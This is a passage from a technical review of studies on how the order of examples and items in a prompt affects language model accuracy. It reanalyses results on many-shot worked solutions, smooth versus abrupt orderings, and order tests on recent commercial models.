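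Suppose the question itself pushes the model towards +1 with a strength of 0.5, so the answer is wrong only if the vote falls below −0.5. With ten examples and 1/i weights, this happens for 5 of the 252 possible label patterns, or 2%. With 1,000 examples it is rarer still, because −0.5 is three standard deviations from the average. Sorting the −1 examples to the end gives the wrong answer at both lengths. If the question has a strength of 0.7, sorting gives the wrong answer with 1,000 examples but not with ten.

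If shuffles matter less in longer prompts, the reason may be that the model's answers depend on more examples. This fits the results of Bertsch and colleagues, but the answers could also have become steadier because they became more accurate. The toy model keeps the strength of the question fixed, so it leaves out any gain in accuracy.

### How real models discount older examples

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the weights in real models. The researchers showed language models sequences of 100 coin tosses and recorded the predicted chance of heads after each toss. The predictions roughly followed Bayesian updating, but they fit better with a rule that multiplies the weight of all earlier tosses by a factor γ at each new toss. Apart from the prior, this is the toy model's second weighting rule. The table gives the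 fitted γ for three pairs of models. Its last two columns apply the toy model's formulas to these values, with (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) as the effective number of examples in a long prompt.

| Model | Fitted factor γ | Effective number of examples | Shuffle spread in a long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.88 | 15.8 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 2.7 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B, base | 0.49 | 2.9 | 0.58 |
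| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.9 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.69 | 5.5 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 21.4 | 0.22 |

The instruction-tuned model discounted more heavily in two of the three pairs. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, ran a similar test on the same three pairs with dice rolls and random numbers. They found discount factors below 1 for every model and report that the tuned versions discounted more. If this carried over to ordinary examples, tuning would make a model more sensitive to shuffles in a long prompt.

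This forgetting probably doesn't carry over directly to labelling tasks. In both studies, the odds changed halfway through the sequence; in Gupta and colleagues' study, the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% after 50 tosses. Forgetting old tosses is sensible in that situation, and a Bayesian learner that expected such changes would do it too. Discount factors as low as 0.31 are also hard to reconcile with the labelling experiments, where accuracy kept rising over hundreds of examples.

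Chlon and colleagues used sequences without a change, and their results point to much lighter discounting. By a standard approximation, a prediction based on m equally weighted tosses out of n is about (1/m − 1/n)/(2 ln 2) bits from the ideal. At 256 symbols, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was 0.020 bits from the ideal, which corresponds to an effective number of about 30 tosses. The 14-billion version was 0.011 bits away, which corresponds to about 50. A discount factor of 0.8 would give a gap of about 0.08 bits. These rough estimates treat uneven weighting as the only source of error, but they suggest that the larger model spread its weight over more of the sequence.

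Gupta and colleagues found that larger models in the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were no better at learning a coin's bias from a sequence of tosses. The largest was mostly worse than the smaller ones. But the test measured how close the predictions were to the true bias, and that closeness also depends on the model's prior.

### What the vote leaves out

The toy model gives the most weight to the end of the prompt, while Herasimchyk and colleagues often found extra influence at both ends. If the weights are symmetrical, so that the first example counts as much as the last, sorting by label doesn't affect the vote, because each label has one favoured end. But with 1,000 examples and weights proportional to 1/i counted from each end, putting one label at both ends and the other in the middle still shifts the vote by 0.71. The most harmful order therefore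 depends on how a model distributes influence across the prompt, and an experiment that only sorts by label can miss it.

The vote also leaves out what the examples are about. A real model can give more weight to an example that resembles the question, wherever it appears in the prompt. If only three of 1,000 examples are relevant, the effective number may be close to three, and adding more irrelevant ones won't make the answer steadier. Chlon and colleagues reordered between 3 and 60 passages of evidence for factual questions and found that variation across orders grew with the number of passages in both models they tested. It grew about two and a half times as steeply in Qwen2.5-7B as in Llama-3.1-8B. Passages of evidence aren't worked examples, but the result shows that a longer prompt doesn't always reduce the effect of order.

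Each example in the toy model also has a fixed label that means the same thing in any position, so the toy model can't represent the possibility that sorting hurts because it separates examples of similar categories. It also has only two labels, while the largest penalty for sorting came from a task with 151 labels.

The toy model is least suited to examples that contain reasoning. A worked solution shows a method as well as an answer, and a language model may copy its steps, length or style. Small early differences can also grow over a long chain of reasoning, while a weighted vote counts each example only once.

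## Many worked solutions as examples

A worked solution is an example that shows the reasoning as well as the answer, such as a geometry problem with its full derivation. It is much longer than a labelled sentence. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) reports 13 tokens in an average example from Banking-77, the collection of bank queries, and between 186 and 408 in examples from four parts of MATH. A 128,000-token prompt therefore holds more than 5,000 bank queries but only 286 to 653 of these mathematics examples.

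The finding that reshuffling examples matters less in long prompts comes from labelling tasks, but researchers have also relied on it for mathematics. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two Gemini models up to 200 examples each on tasks that included mathematics word problems. They didn't vary the order because they expected it to have "little to no effect", citing Bertsch and colleagues, who had tested labelling.

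*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* compared different orders on four reasoning tasks, and arranging the examples from easy to hard gave no significant gain in any of 12 comparisons. But the examples contained only questions and answers, and the prompt told the model to give only the answer, so the results don't show what happens when the examples include written-out reasoning.

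### When extra solutions help

Writing hundreds of solutions by hand takes a lot of work, so in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues had the model write them. The model attempts problems with known answers, and only attempts that reach the right answer go into the prompt. More examples often helped Gemini 1.5 Pro, but in *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners* (2024), Yuan, Feng and colleagues point out that on six of Agarwal and colleagues' eleven benchmarks, the best results came with fewer examples than the maximum tried.

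Yuan and colleagues explain such declines by competition for attention. When a model produces an answer, it divides a fixed amount of attention between the examples and the question:

result = (1 − λ) × (contribution of the question) + λ × (contribution of the examples)

The share λ grows as the prompt gets longer, so the question counts for less. To test this, Yuan and colleagues padded each of 100 examples with blank spaces, which carry no information. A 7-billion-parameter model then paid less attention to the question, and its accuracy fell. The formula also suggests that order could matter more in long prompts, because order acts mainly through the examples' contribution, which λ multiplies. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this possibility.

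Zou and colleagues ran 12 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Extra mathematics examples helped only if they included step-by-step solutions and the model was strong. They also measured the score after removing the tenth of the examples least similar to the question, and divided it by the score after removing the most similar tenth. On most labelling tasks the ratio was well above 1, so the models relied heavily on the few examples that resembled the question. On mathematics it was close to 1, which they take as a sign that models learn from all the examples together. The ratio would also be close to 1 if the examples made little difference.

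Even in a long prompt, a few worked solutions may account for most of the gain in accuracy. *From Few to Many* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each example contributed to Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on three reasoning tasks. On a task of working out what a pronoun refers to, fewer than 20 of the best examples gave almost the same accuracy as all 42. The rest added a few points, possibly no more than the variation Wan and colleagues saw when they reshuffled the prompt. If accuracy depends mostly on a few examples, their order could still matter.

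### Five random orders, up to 128 solutions

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, by Chung and colleagues, has the most direct test of example order with many worked solutions. It compares labelling tasks with reasoning problems from GSM8K, several MATH subjects, and DetectiveQA, which asks questions about detective novels. The prompts contain at most 128 examples because a geometry solution is about 30 times as long as an example from Banking-77, a labelling task.

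They tested four instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They also tested four reasoning models: Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, QwQ with 32 billion and DeepSeek-R1 with 685 billion.

As examples were added, the instruction-tuned models' accuracy rose steadily on labelling tasks, but on reasoning tasks it was unstable and often fell, even for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The reasoning models generally improved. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 solutions to 73.1% with 128, and its own reasoning before each answer became 24% shorter. When Chung and colleagues switched off that reasoning and kept the same 128 solutions in the prompt, accuracy fell to 65.8%.

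The spread in results across five random example orders stayed low on labelling tasks but rose with the number of examples on reasoning tasks. Chung and colleagues report this rise for both kinds of model and conclude that order matters more as worked solutions are added.

### Checking the claim against the replication

Chung and colleagues repeated the measurement on a newly drawn set of examples, again with five random orders, and reported that the same trends persisted. The table gives the order spread in percentage points. The largest prompts had 128 solutions for number theory and 90 for geometry.

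| Model and task | Source of the solutions | 16 | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | Dataset | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | The model itself | 1.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | Dataset | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | The model itself | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | A stronger model | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 2.01 |
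| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | Dataset | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | The model itself (wrong answers) | 1.19 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | Dataset | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | The model itself (wrong answers) | 0.72 | 1.13 | 1.62 | 1.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | A stronger model | 2.05 | 2.06 | 1.05 | 0.52 |

Between 16 solutions and the largest number, the spread rises in five rows and falls in five. For Qwen3-14B with dataset solutions, it ends slightly below where it started, although the reported spread for that model grew in the original experiment.

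Each figure comes from only five orders, so some rises and falls will be due to chance. The usual test divides the larger squared spread by the smaller. If the true spread didn't change, the ratio for a rise would exceed about 6.4 only 5% of the time, so the measured spread has to grow about 2.5-fold to count as significant. The ratio is 3.6 for Qwen2.5-14B with dataset solutions, and for Llama-3.1-8B it is 3.1 at the largest size and 5.1 at its peak with 32 solutions, all below 6.4.

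Only two of the ten rows pass, both with solutions written by a stronger model. The spread rises from 0.61 to 2.01 for Qwen3-8B, a squared ratio of 10.9, but falls from 2.05 to 0.52 for Llama, a squared ratio of 15.5. Since each row could pass in either direction, chance alone would produce one passing row on average, and two or more about a quarter of the time.

The test is also weak, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the spread stayed constant. If order sensitivity doubled, the test would detect it only about a third of the time with five orders at each size, and about 80% of the time with 15. Two rows also rise at every step and one falls at every step. By chance, one row in 24 would rise at every step, on average.

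Whether the spread rises or falls seems to depend on the source of the solutions. With dataset solutions, it rises in three rows of four and ends, on average (a geometric mean), about 1.5 times as high as it began. With solutions that the model wrote itself, it falls in three rows of four and ends, on average, at about 0.7 times its starting level. Neither average is far enough from 1 to rule out chance. Still, the growth that Chung and colleagues report came from dataset solutions, and it may not apply when the model writes its own.

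For Llama, the source of the solutions mattered much more than their number. At every prompt size, its spread was four to seven times as large with dataset solutions as with its own, and all four variance ratios were above 15. Accuracy was also higher with its own solutions, about 36% against 22% to 33% with dataset solutions, even though all of its own solutions in this comparison ended in wrong answers.

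Llama's spreads are too large to come from answers flipping independently between right and wrong, which at its accuracy could produce a spread of at most about two points on the 479 geometry problems. As with the distilled models, some orders must have made many problems fail together, perhaps because the answers were unreadable or because the model imitated solutions it couldn't follow.

Most of the other spreads are small enough to be noise. Chung and colleagues don't report repeated runs with the same order, and they used each developer's recommended decoding settings, which usually include some randomness. For Qwen3-14B, a spread of 0.76 points on 540 number theory problems corresponds to about 6% of answers changing between right and wrong from one run to another. *Exact on Paper* found about the same rate on hard mathematics problems when the prompt hadn't changed. For Qwen2.5-14B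 on geometry, a constant rate of 12% would give a true spread of 1.1 points at every prompt size, and spreads measured from five runs could easily be as different as 0.83 and 1.58.

These spreads are also not large compared with those for short prompts. With eight examples, Li and colleagues found an average order spread of 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH across mostly smaller models. The spread for Qwen2.5-14B with 90 geometry solutions falls between these two averages.

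### Do the solutions teach a procedure?

Chung and colleagues explain the growth they report by comparing a long prompt to a course of study. On this view, a model can use labelled examples in any order, like entries in a reference table. Worked solutions, however, teach a method, and each one changes how the model processes the next, so their order matters more as the prompt gets longer.

Part of their evidence comes from comparing similar and dissimilar worked examples. For each test question, they built one prompt from the most similar training questions and another from the least similar. The similar examples did better on Banking-77 but worse on geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA.

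One question asked for a length in a right-angled triangle with sides of 60 and 80, cut by a line from the right angle to the longest side. The most similar example also had right-angled triangles in a diagram, but its solution relied on their 60-degree angles, so the method didn't transfer. Such examples would mislead a model that only looked up similar questions.

A more direct test kept every question and its final answer but replaced the reasoning in each example with the reasoning from the first. The prompt kept its format and approximate length, but 127 of the 128 solutions now had reasoning for a different problem. The table shows accuracy on geometry.

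| Model | Reasoning in the examples | 16 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Correct for each problem | 57.62% | 67.01% |
| Qwen3-8B | Same chain everywhere | 57.62% | 65.76% |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct for each problem | 66.17% | 73.07% |
| Qwen3-14B | Same chain everywhere | 67.01% | 70.56% |

The replacement made almost no difference with 16 examples, but with 128 it lowered accuracy by 1.3 and 2.5 points. Chung and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the models learn procedures from the examples.

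The effect is small, however, at 6 problems out of 479 for the smaller model and 12 for the larger. The replication found spreads of up to two points between example orders for Qwen3-8B, so a single run of each prompt could show a gap of 1.3 points even if there were no real difference.

Most of the benefit of a long prompt also remained after the replacement. From 16 to 128 examples, Qwen3-8B gained 9.4 points with correct reasoning and 8.1 with the same chain repeated. Qwen3-14B gained 6.9 and 3.6. Much of the gain therefore didn't depend on the individual solutions. The models may have learned the kind of problem to expect, the form of the answer, or how long to reason.

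The experiment also doesn't reorder the examples, so it can't show that order matters because the solutions teach a method. Shuffling the examples in both versions of the prompt would test this. If learning a procedure causes order sensitivity, results should vary less across orders when every example has the same chain than when each has its correct solution.

### Smooth and abrupt orders

Li and colleagues searched for the best order of examples for GSM8K and for MATH, and the best order for each did no better than an average order on the other. If order matters, some orders should be reliably better than others. The search also doesn't show what makes an order good.

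Chung and colleagues propose that a good order moves smoothly from one idea to the next. They convert each solution into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, so that the prompt traces a path from the first vector to the last. At each example, they measure how sharply the path turns:

θᵢ = arccos( (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) · (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) / (‖eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁‖ × ‖eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ‖) )

Here eᵢ is the vector of the i-th example. An angle of 0° means the path continues straight ahead, and 180° means it doubles back. Across random orders of 128 solutions, sharper turns correlated with lower accuracy (−0.47 to −0.63 on three mathematics subjects). If each of these correlations came from five orders of one model, it would have to reach about −0.88 to be significant by the usual test, though a weaker correlation would be enough if several models were included.

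Chung and colleagues also use the turns to explain why order spread would grow with more examples. They argue that a longer random order is more likely to contain sharp jumps, which make accuracy vary more. But every long random order contains many jumps, so long orders should resemble each other more than short ones do. A prompt with 16 examples has 14 turns and one with 128 has 126. If the turns were independent, the average turn would vary a third as much between random orders of the longer prompt. The total amount of turning would vary more, but the explanation works only if the total is what harms the model, and they calculated their correlations from the average.

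Their best test of the idea compares two orders of the same examples on Qwen3-14B and GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI. A search procedure built both orders by placing similar solutions next to each other, but it favoured gentle turns in one (the smooth order) and sharp turns in the other. The table shows the smooth order's lead in percentage points.

| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
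|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 7.7 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, geometry | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 6.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The smooth order did better in all 16 comparisons. The comparisons share questions and examples, so they aren't independent, but such a consistent result is hard to attribute to noise. This is the best evidence here that the order of worked solutions matters even for a strong commercial model and prompts with dozens of examples.

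As solutions are added, GPT-5.2's gap between orders nearly vanishes on geometry and grows slightly on number theory, while Qwen3-14B's grows on geometry and shrinks on number theory. Averaged over these four cases, the gap falls by more than half, so the results don't support the claim that order matters more with more solutions.

This counts against the proposed explanation in particular. If sharp turns become more harmful as the prompt gets longer, an order built to contain 126 of them should do more harm than one with 14. A longer prompt also gives the search more neighbours to choose from, so it should be easier to make the two orders differ.

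High accuracy could explain part of the shrinking gap between orders. On number theory, Qwen3-14B's accuracy with the abrupt order rose from 79.3% to 90.4%, which left less room for a gap. But this can't explain the result for GPT-5.2 on geometry, where accuracy stayed between 73% and 80%. There the gap shrank mainly because accuracy with the smooth order fell 5.3 points between 16 and 128 examples, while accuracy with the abrupt order rose only 1.9 points.

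The gaps at the largest size are also close to noise. Chung and colleagues built a second smooth order for each prompt, with vectors from a different program. Over 24 pairs of results on three tasks, the two smooth orders differed by 1.2 points on average, and by 4.0 points for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 examples. Two of the four gaps at 128 examples are smaller than 1.2 points.

DetectiveQA fits their claim better. They report no abrupt order for it but compare a smooth order with the original. GPT-5.2's gain from the smooth order rose from 0 points with 16 examples to 2.6 with 128, and Qwen3-14B's rose from 0.7 to 2.6. The scores are consistent with a test of 154 questions, so a gain of 2.6 points would be four questions. On geometry, GPT-5.2 gained 5.2 points from the smooth order over the original order with 16 examples, 5.4 with 64 and 0.2 with 128.

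## Tests on current commercial models

The companies behind the leading commercial models rarely publish the models' size or training details. Researchers can still reorder the examples in a prompt and count how many answers change, but they can't tell whether size, instruction tuning or something else explains the changes.

Comparing successive versions doesn't solve this, because the size, training data, tuning and default amount of reasoning may all change together. Companies can also update a model without changing its version name, so Paruchuri and colleagues report the dates of their tests (4 to 25 May 2026) along with the model names.

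The researchers tested 18 models that process both text and images. Six were closed models, two each from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Gemini models ran at temperature 0, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models don't accept a temperature setting. The researchers let Gemini and Claude use up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning, and set OpenAI's models to "medium" reasoning effort as the closest match. Differences between companies' models may therefore come from these settings.

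### Subtracting same-order repeats

Paruchuri and colleagues reran prompts with the order unchanged for only two of the six closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using six runs per question to match the six orders. Subtracting the flips seen in these repeats made a large difference on the medical passages described earlier and on other tests. When they reordered the images in medical questions, Pro flipped its answer on 10% of questions and Flash on 14%, compared with 3% and 10% for identical prompts. Flash's four-point excess is only about eight of 195 questions, which could be chance.

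Raising the temperature made the order effect harder to see. For reordered answer options, Pro's excess fell from 5.2 points at temperature 0 to 1.7 at higher temperatures, and Flash's fell from 4.9 to 2.2. At higher temperatures, random word choice already changes many answers, so reordering can add few new flips even if order still matters. The swing in accuracy between orders, corrected for noise, fell much less (from 13.4 to 10.2 points for Pro).

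The four other closed models had no such control. In a separate check, the researchers made three identical calls for each question and order. The answers disagreed in 6% of cases for Claude Opus 4.7, 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 29% for ChatGPT 5.5 and 31% for ChatGPT 5.4-mini. ChatGPT 5.5's average flip rate in the main tests was only 19%. The two figures can't be subtracted because they come from different runs, but this much variation between identical calls could account for many of the flips.

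However, taking the majority of the three answers changed the flip rates by no more than four points. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time, the majority of three calls gives it 97% of the time, and the chance of any disagreement over six orders falls from 47% to 16%. Majority voting should therefore have removed many flips caused by this kind of noise. It would do little for questions that the model answers almost at random, so the check makes noise a less likely explanation for the flips but doesn't rule it out.

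Across all 18 models, those with higher estimated ability had lower flip rates (a rank correlation of about −0.95). Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest average flip rate, at 13.4%. Estimated ability and flip rate aren't independent, because the researchers calculated both from the same answers and accurate models have less room to flip. The tests moved answer options, passages, documents and images, but not examples.

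One experiment avoids comparing different models by varying how long a single model could reason. Raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning limit from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens lowered its flip rate from 41% to 28% on hard medical questions, but the rate stayed at 10–11% on easier multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. More reasoning seems to help when answers are unstable to begin with. However, each setting had at most 100 questions, and no limit was tested more than once, so part of the fall could be a reduction in noise.

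### Reordering examples in two Gemini models

Paruchuri and colleagues also reordered worked examples in the same two Gemini models. On 200 GSM8K problems, at most one answer flipped (0–0.5%). On 156 tasks from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, 32–54% of answers flipped.

The GSM8K result contrasts clearly with those from small open models. Li and colleagues found an average spread of 1.4 points for such models on 500 GSM8K problems. If flips are independent, that corresponds to about 20% of questions flipping between right and wrong from one random order to another. Noise can't be hiding an order effect in the Gemini result either, because noise would normally add flips and there were almost none.

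However, GSM8K is an easy test for models this strong. If a model solves 98% of the problems, at most about 4% can flip between two orders, so a flip rate near zero on school arithmetic is weak evidence about harder mathematics. The same researchers found a similar pattern when they reordered descriptions of software tools. None of 200 items flipped when each request clearly called for one tool, but on a harder set 52% flipped for Pro and 55% for Flash.

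The programming figure is harder to interpret because Paruchuri and colleagues don't define a "flip" for code. It could mean a different program or a change in whether the program passes the tests. Their explanation suggests they mean a different program, since they write that a task can have several equivalent solutions and that the order of the examples may affect which one the model prefers. Two correct programs with different variable names could then count as a flip. If flips meant changes between pass and fail, up to 54% of these short exercises would have failed under at least one order, which seems high for such strong models.

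Another part of the same study shows how much the method of comparing answers can matter. For questions with paragraph-length answers, the raw text changed between orders in 81–99% of cases. When an AI judge decided whether the answers were equivalent, the rate fell by 10 to 90 points, depending on the model and the test. The programming rate is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often order affects whether the code works. It also includes noise, because the study didn't repeat the prompts with examples in the same order.

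The main text reports the GSM8K result as one of two reliable cases where order had no effect, but the programming rates appear only in an appendix. Paruchuri and colleagues say they moved the experiment there partly because they had run it only on Gemini, so it couldn't support a claim about all 18 models. They also consider prompts with examples "increasingly outside the deployment-default regime", meaning that fewer deployed systems include examples by default, but they give no usage figures. If they are right, order sensitivity matters to fewer users than it did in 2021, but it remains a problem for anyone who puts labelled examples or worked solutions in a prompt.

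These two Gemini models and GPT-5.2, which did better with smoothly ordered solutions, seem to be the newest commercial models with published results on example order. No published test appears to cover models released since mid-2026.

### Reordering the question itself

Several studies of closed models keep the examples fixed and reorder parts of the question. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They reordered the two sentences in a paraphrase test, the two answers in a test of human preferences, the passages in a search task, and the options in two multiple-choice exams. They ran each test with no examples in the prompt and with two to five.

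Without examples, reordering lowered F1 by an average of about 2 points for GPT-4o and 3 points for GPT-4o mini. With examples, the average drops were about 1.6 and 2.4 points, so adding examples helped only slightly. In the preference test, examples made GPT-4o mini less stable. Reordering lowered its score by 5 points without examples (from 0.56 to 0.51) and by 7 with them (from 0.55 to 0.48).

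Guan and colleagues compared scores on each dataset in its original order and after shuffling, and shuffling almost always lowered the score. If order didn't matter, shuffling should raise the score about as often as it lowers it. They suggest that the models had learned patterns that shuffling breaks, or had been trained on some of the test material. A dataset's original order may also contain clues, as when a search engine has already put the better passages first. Guan and colleagues don't report results from repeated runs in the same order or the share of answers that changed.

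*A, B, C, or Stable?*, a newer comparison, tested the order of answer options and found a similar ranking. The GPT and Claude models changed their answers less often than the Qwen model when the options were reordered, and the Llama model changed its answers most often. Versions that reasoned before answering weren't consistently steadier. Neither study can separate the effect of size from the effect of training, and a model that is sensitive to the order of answer options may not be sensitive to the order of examples.

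### Two thousand items to count

The largest order effects in current commercial models come from a task with no examples. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 15 models a list of 2,000 short, unlabeled texts, such as fragments of film reviews, and asked which of two labels was more common. The list contained 1,100 items of one kind and 900 of the other. Two models had already classified every item correctly when given one at a time, so the difficulty was mainly in processing them all together.

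The tests used the same items in seven kinds of order. One was a random shuffle and the other six were designed, for instance with all the majority items first, last or in the middle. For each of four closed models, the table shows the average accuracy over all orders and the gap between the best and worst kinds of order.

| Model | Average accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 40.0 |
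| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2% | 46.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.0% | 67.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58.1% | 70.0 |

All 15 models had a gap of at least 40 points. These figures exclude runs without a usable answer, which made up about 90% or more of the runs for two open models that often reached their output limit. If such runs count as wrong, the gap falls below 40 points for three models, all open. The gaps for the four closed models in the table stay the same or shrink by only a few points.

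Picking the best and worst orders after seeing the results exaggerates the gap between them. Each model had 30 runs per designed order, covering five tasks, two choices of majority label and three sets of items. If a model were right 80% of the time under every order, chance alone would produce a gap of about 20 points between the best and worst of seven orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap is twice that. The direction was also consistent, with the models generally doing best when the majority items came first.

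A model can have low average accuracy on this task and still show a very large order effect. If it always answered with the label of the first block, it would be right whenever the majority came first and wrong whenever the majority came last. Its accuracy would average 50% over the two orders, the same as guessing, but would differ by 100 points between them.

The models' written reasoning may explain why the start of the list mattered so much. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer, from four models whose full reasoning they could see. In 72% of them, the model mainly mentioned consecutive items from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200. Telling models to process every item didn't reliably help. In the three models they tested with different instructions, the gap stayed between 43 and 74 points.

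These gaps can't be used to estimate sensitivity to example order. The items have no answers attached, and the model must use nearly all of them to be sure of the majority. With worked examples, a model may need only the few that resemble the question, so skipping the rest may do little harm. The bias here is towards early items, whereas recency bias favours the last examples. The most harmful orders were deliberately designed, so the gaps don't show how much accuracy would vary between random shuffles.

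The results show that strong commercial models don't treat a long list as an unordered set, even when the task requires it. The gaps also tended to widen as the list grew from 100 to 2,000 items. If models likewise use only some of the labelled examples in a long prompt, the order could determine which ones. Testing this would require giving a closed model hundreds of labelled examples in random orders and sorted by label, and repeating runs with the same order for comparison.
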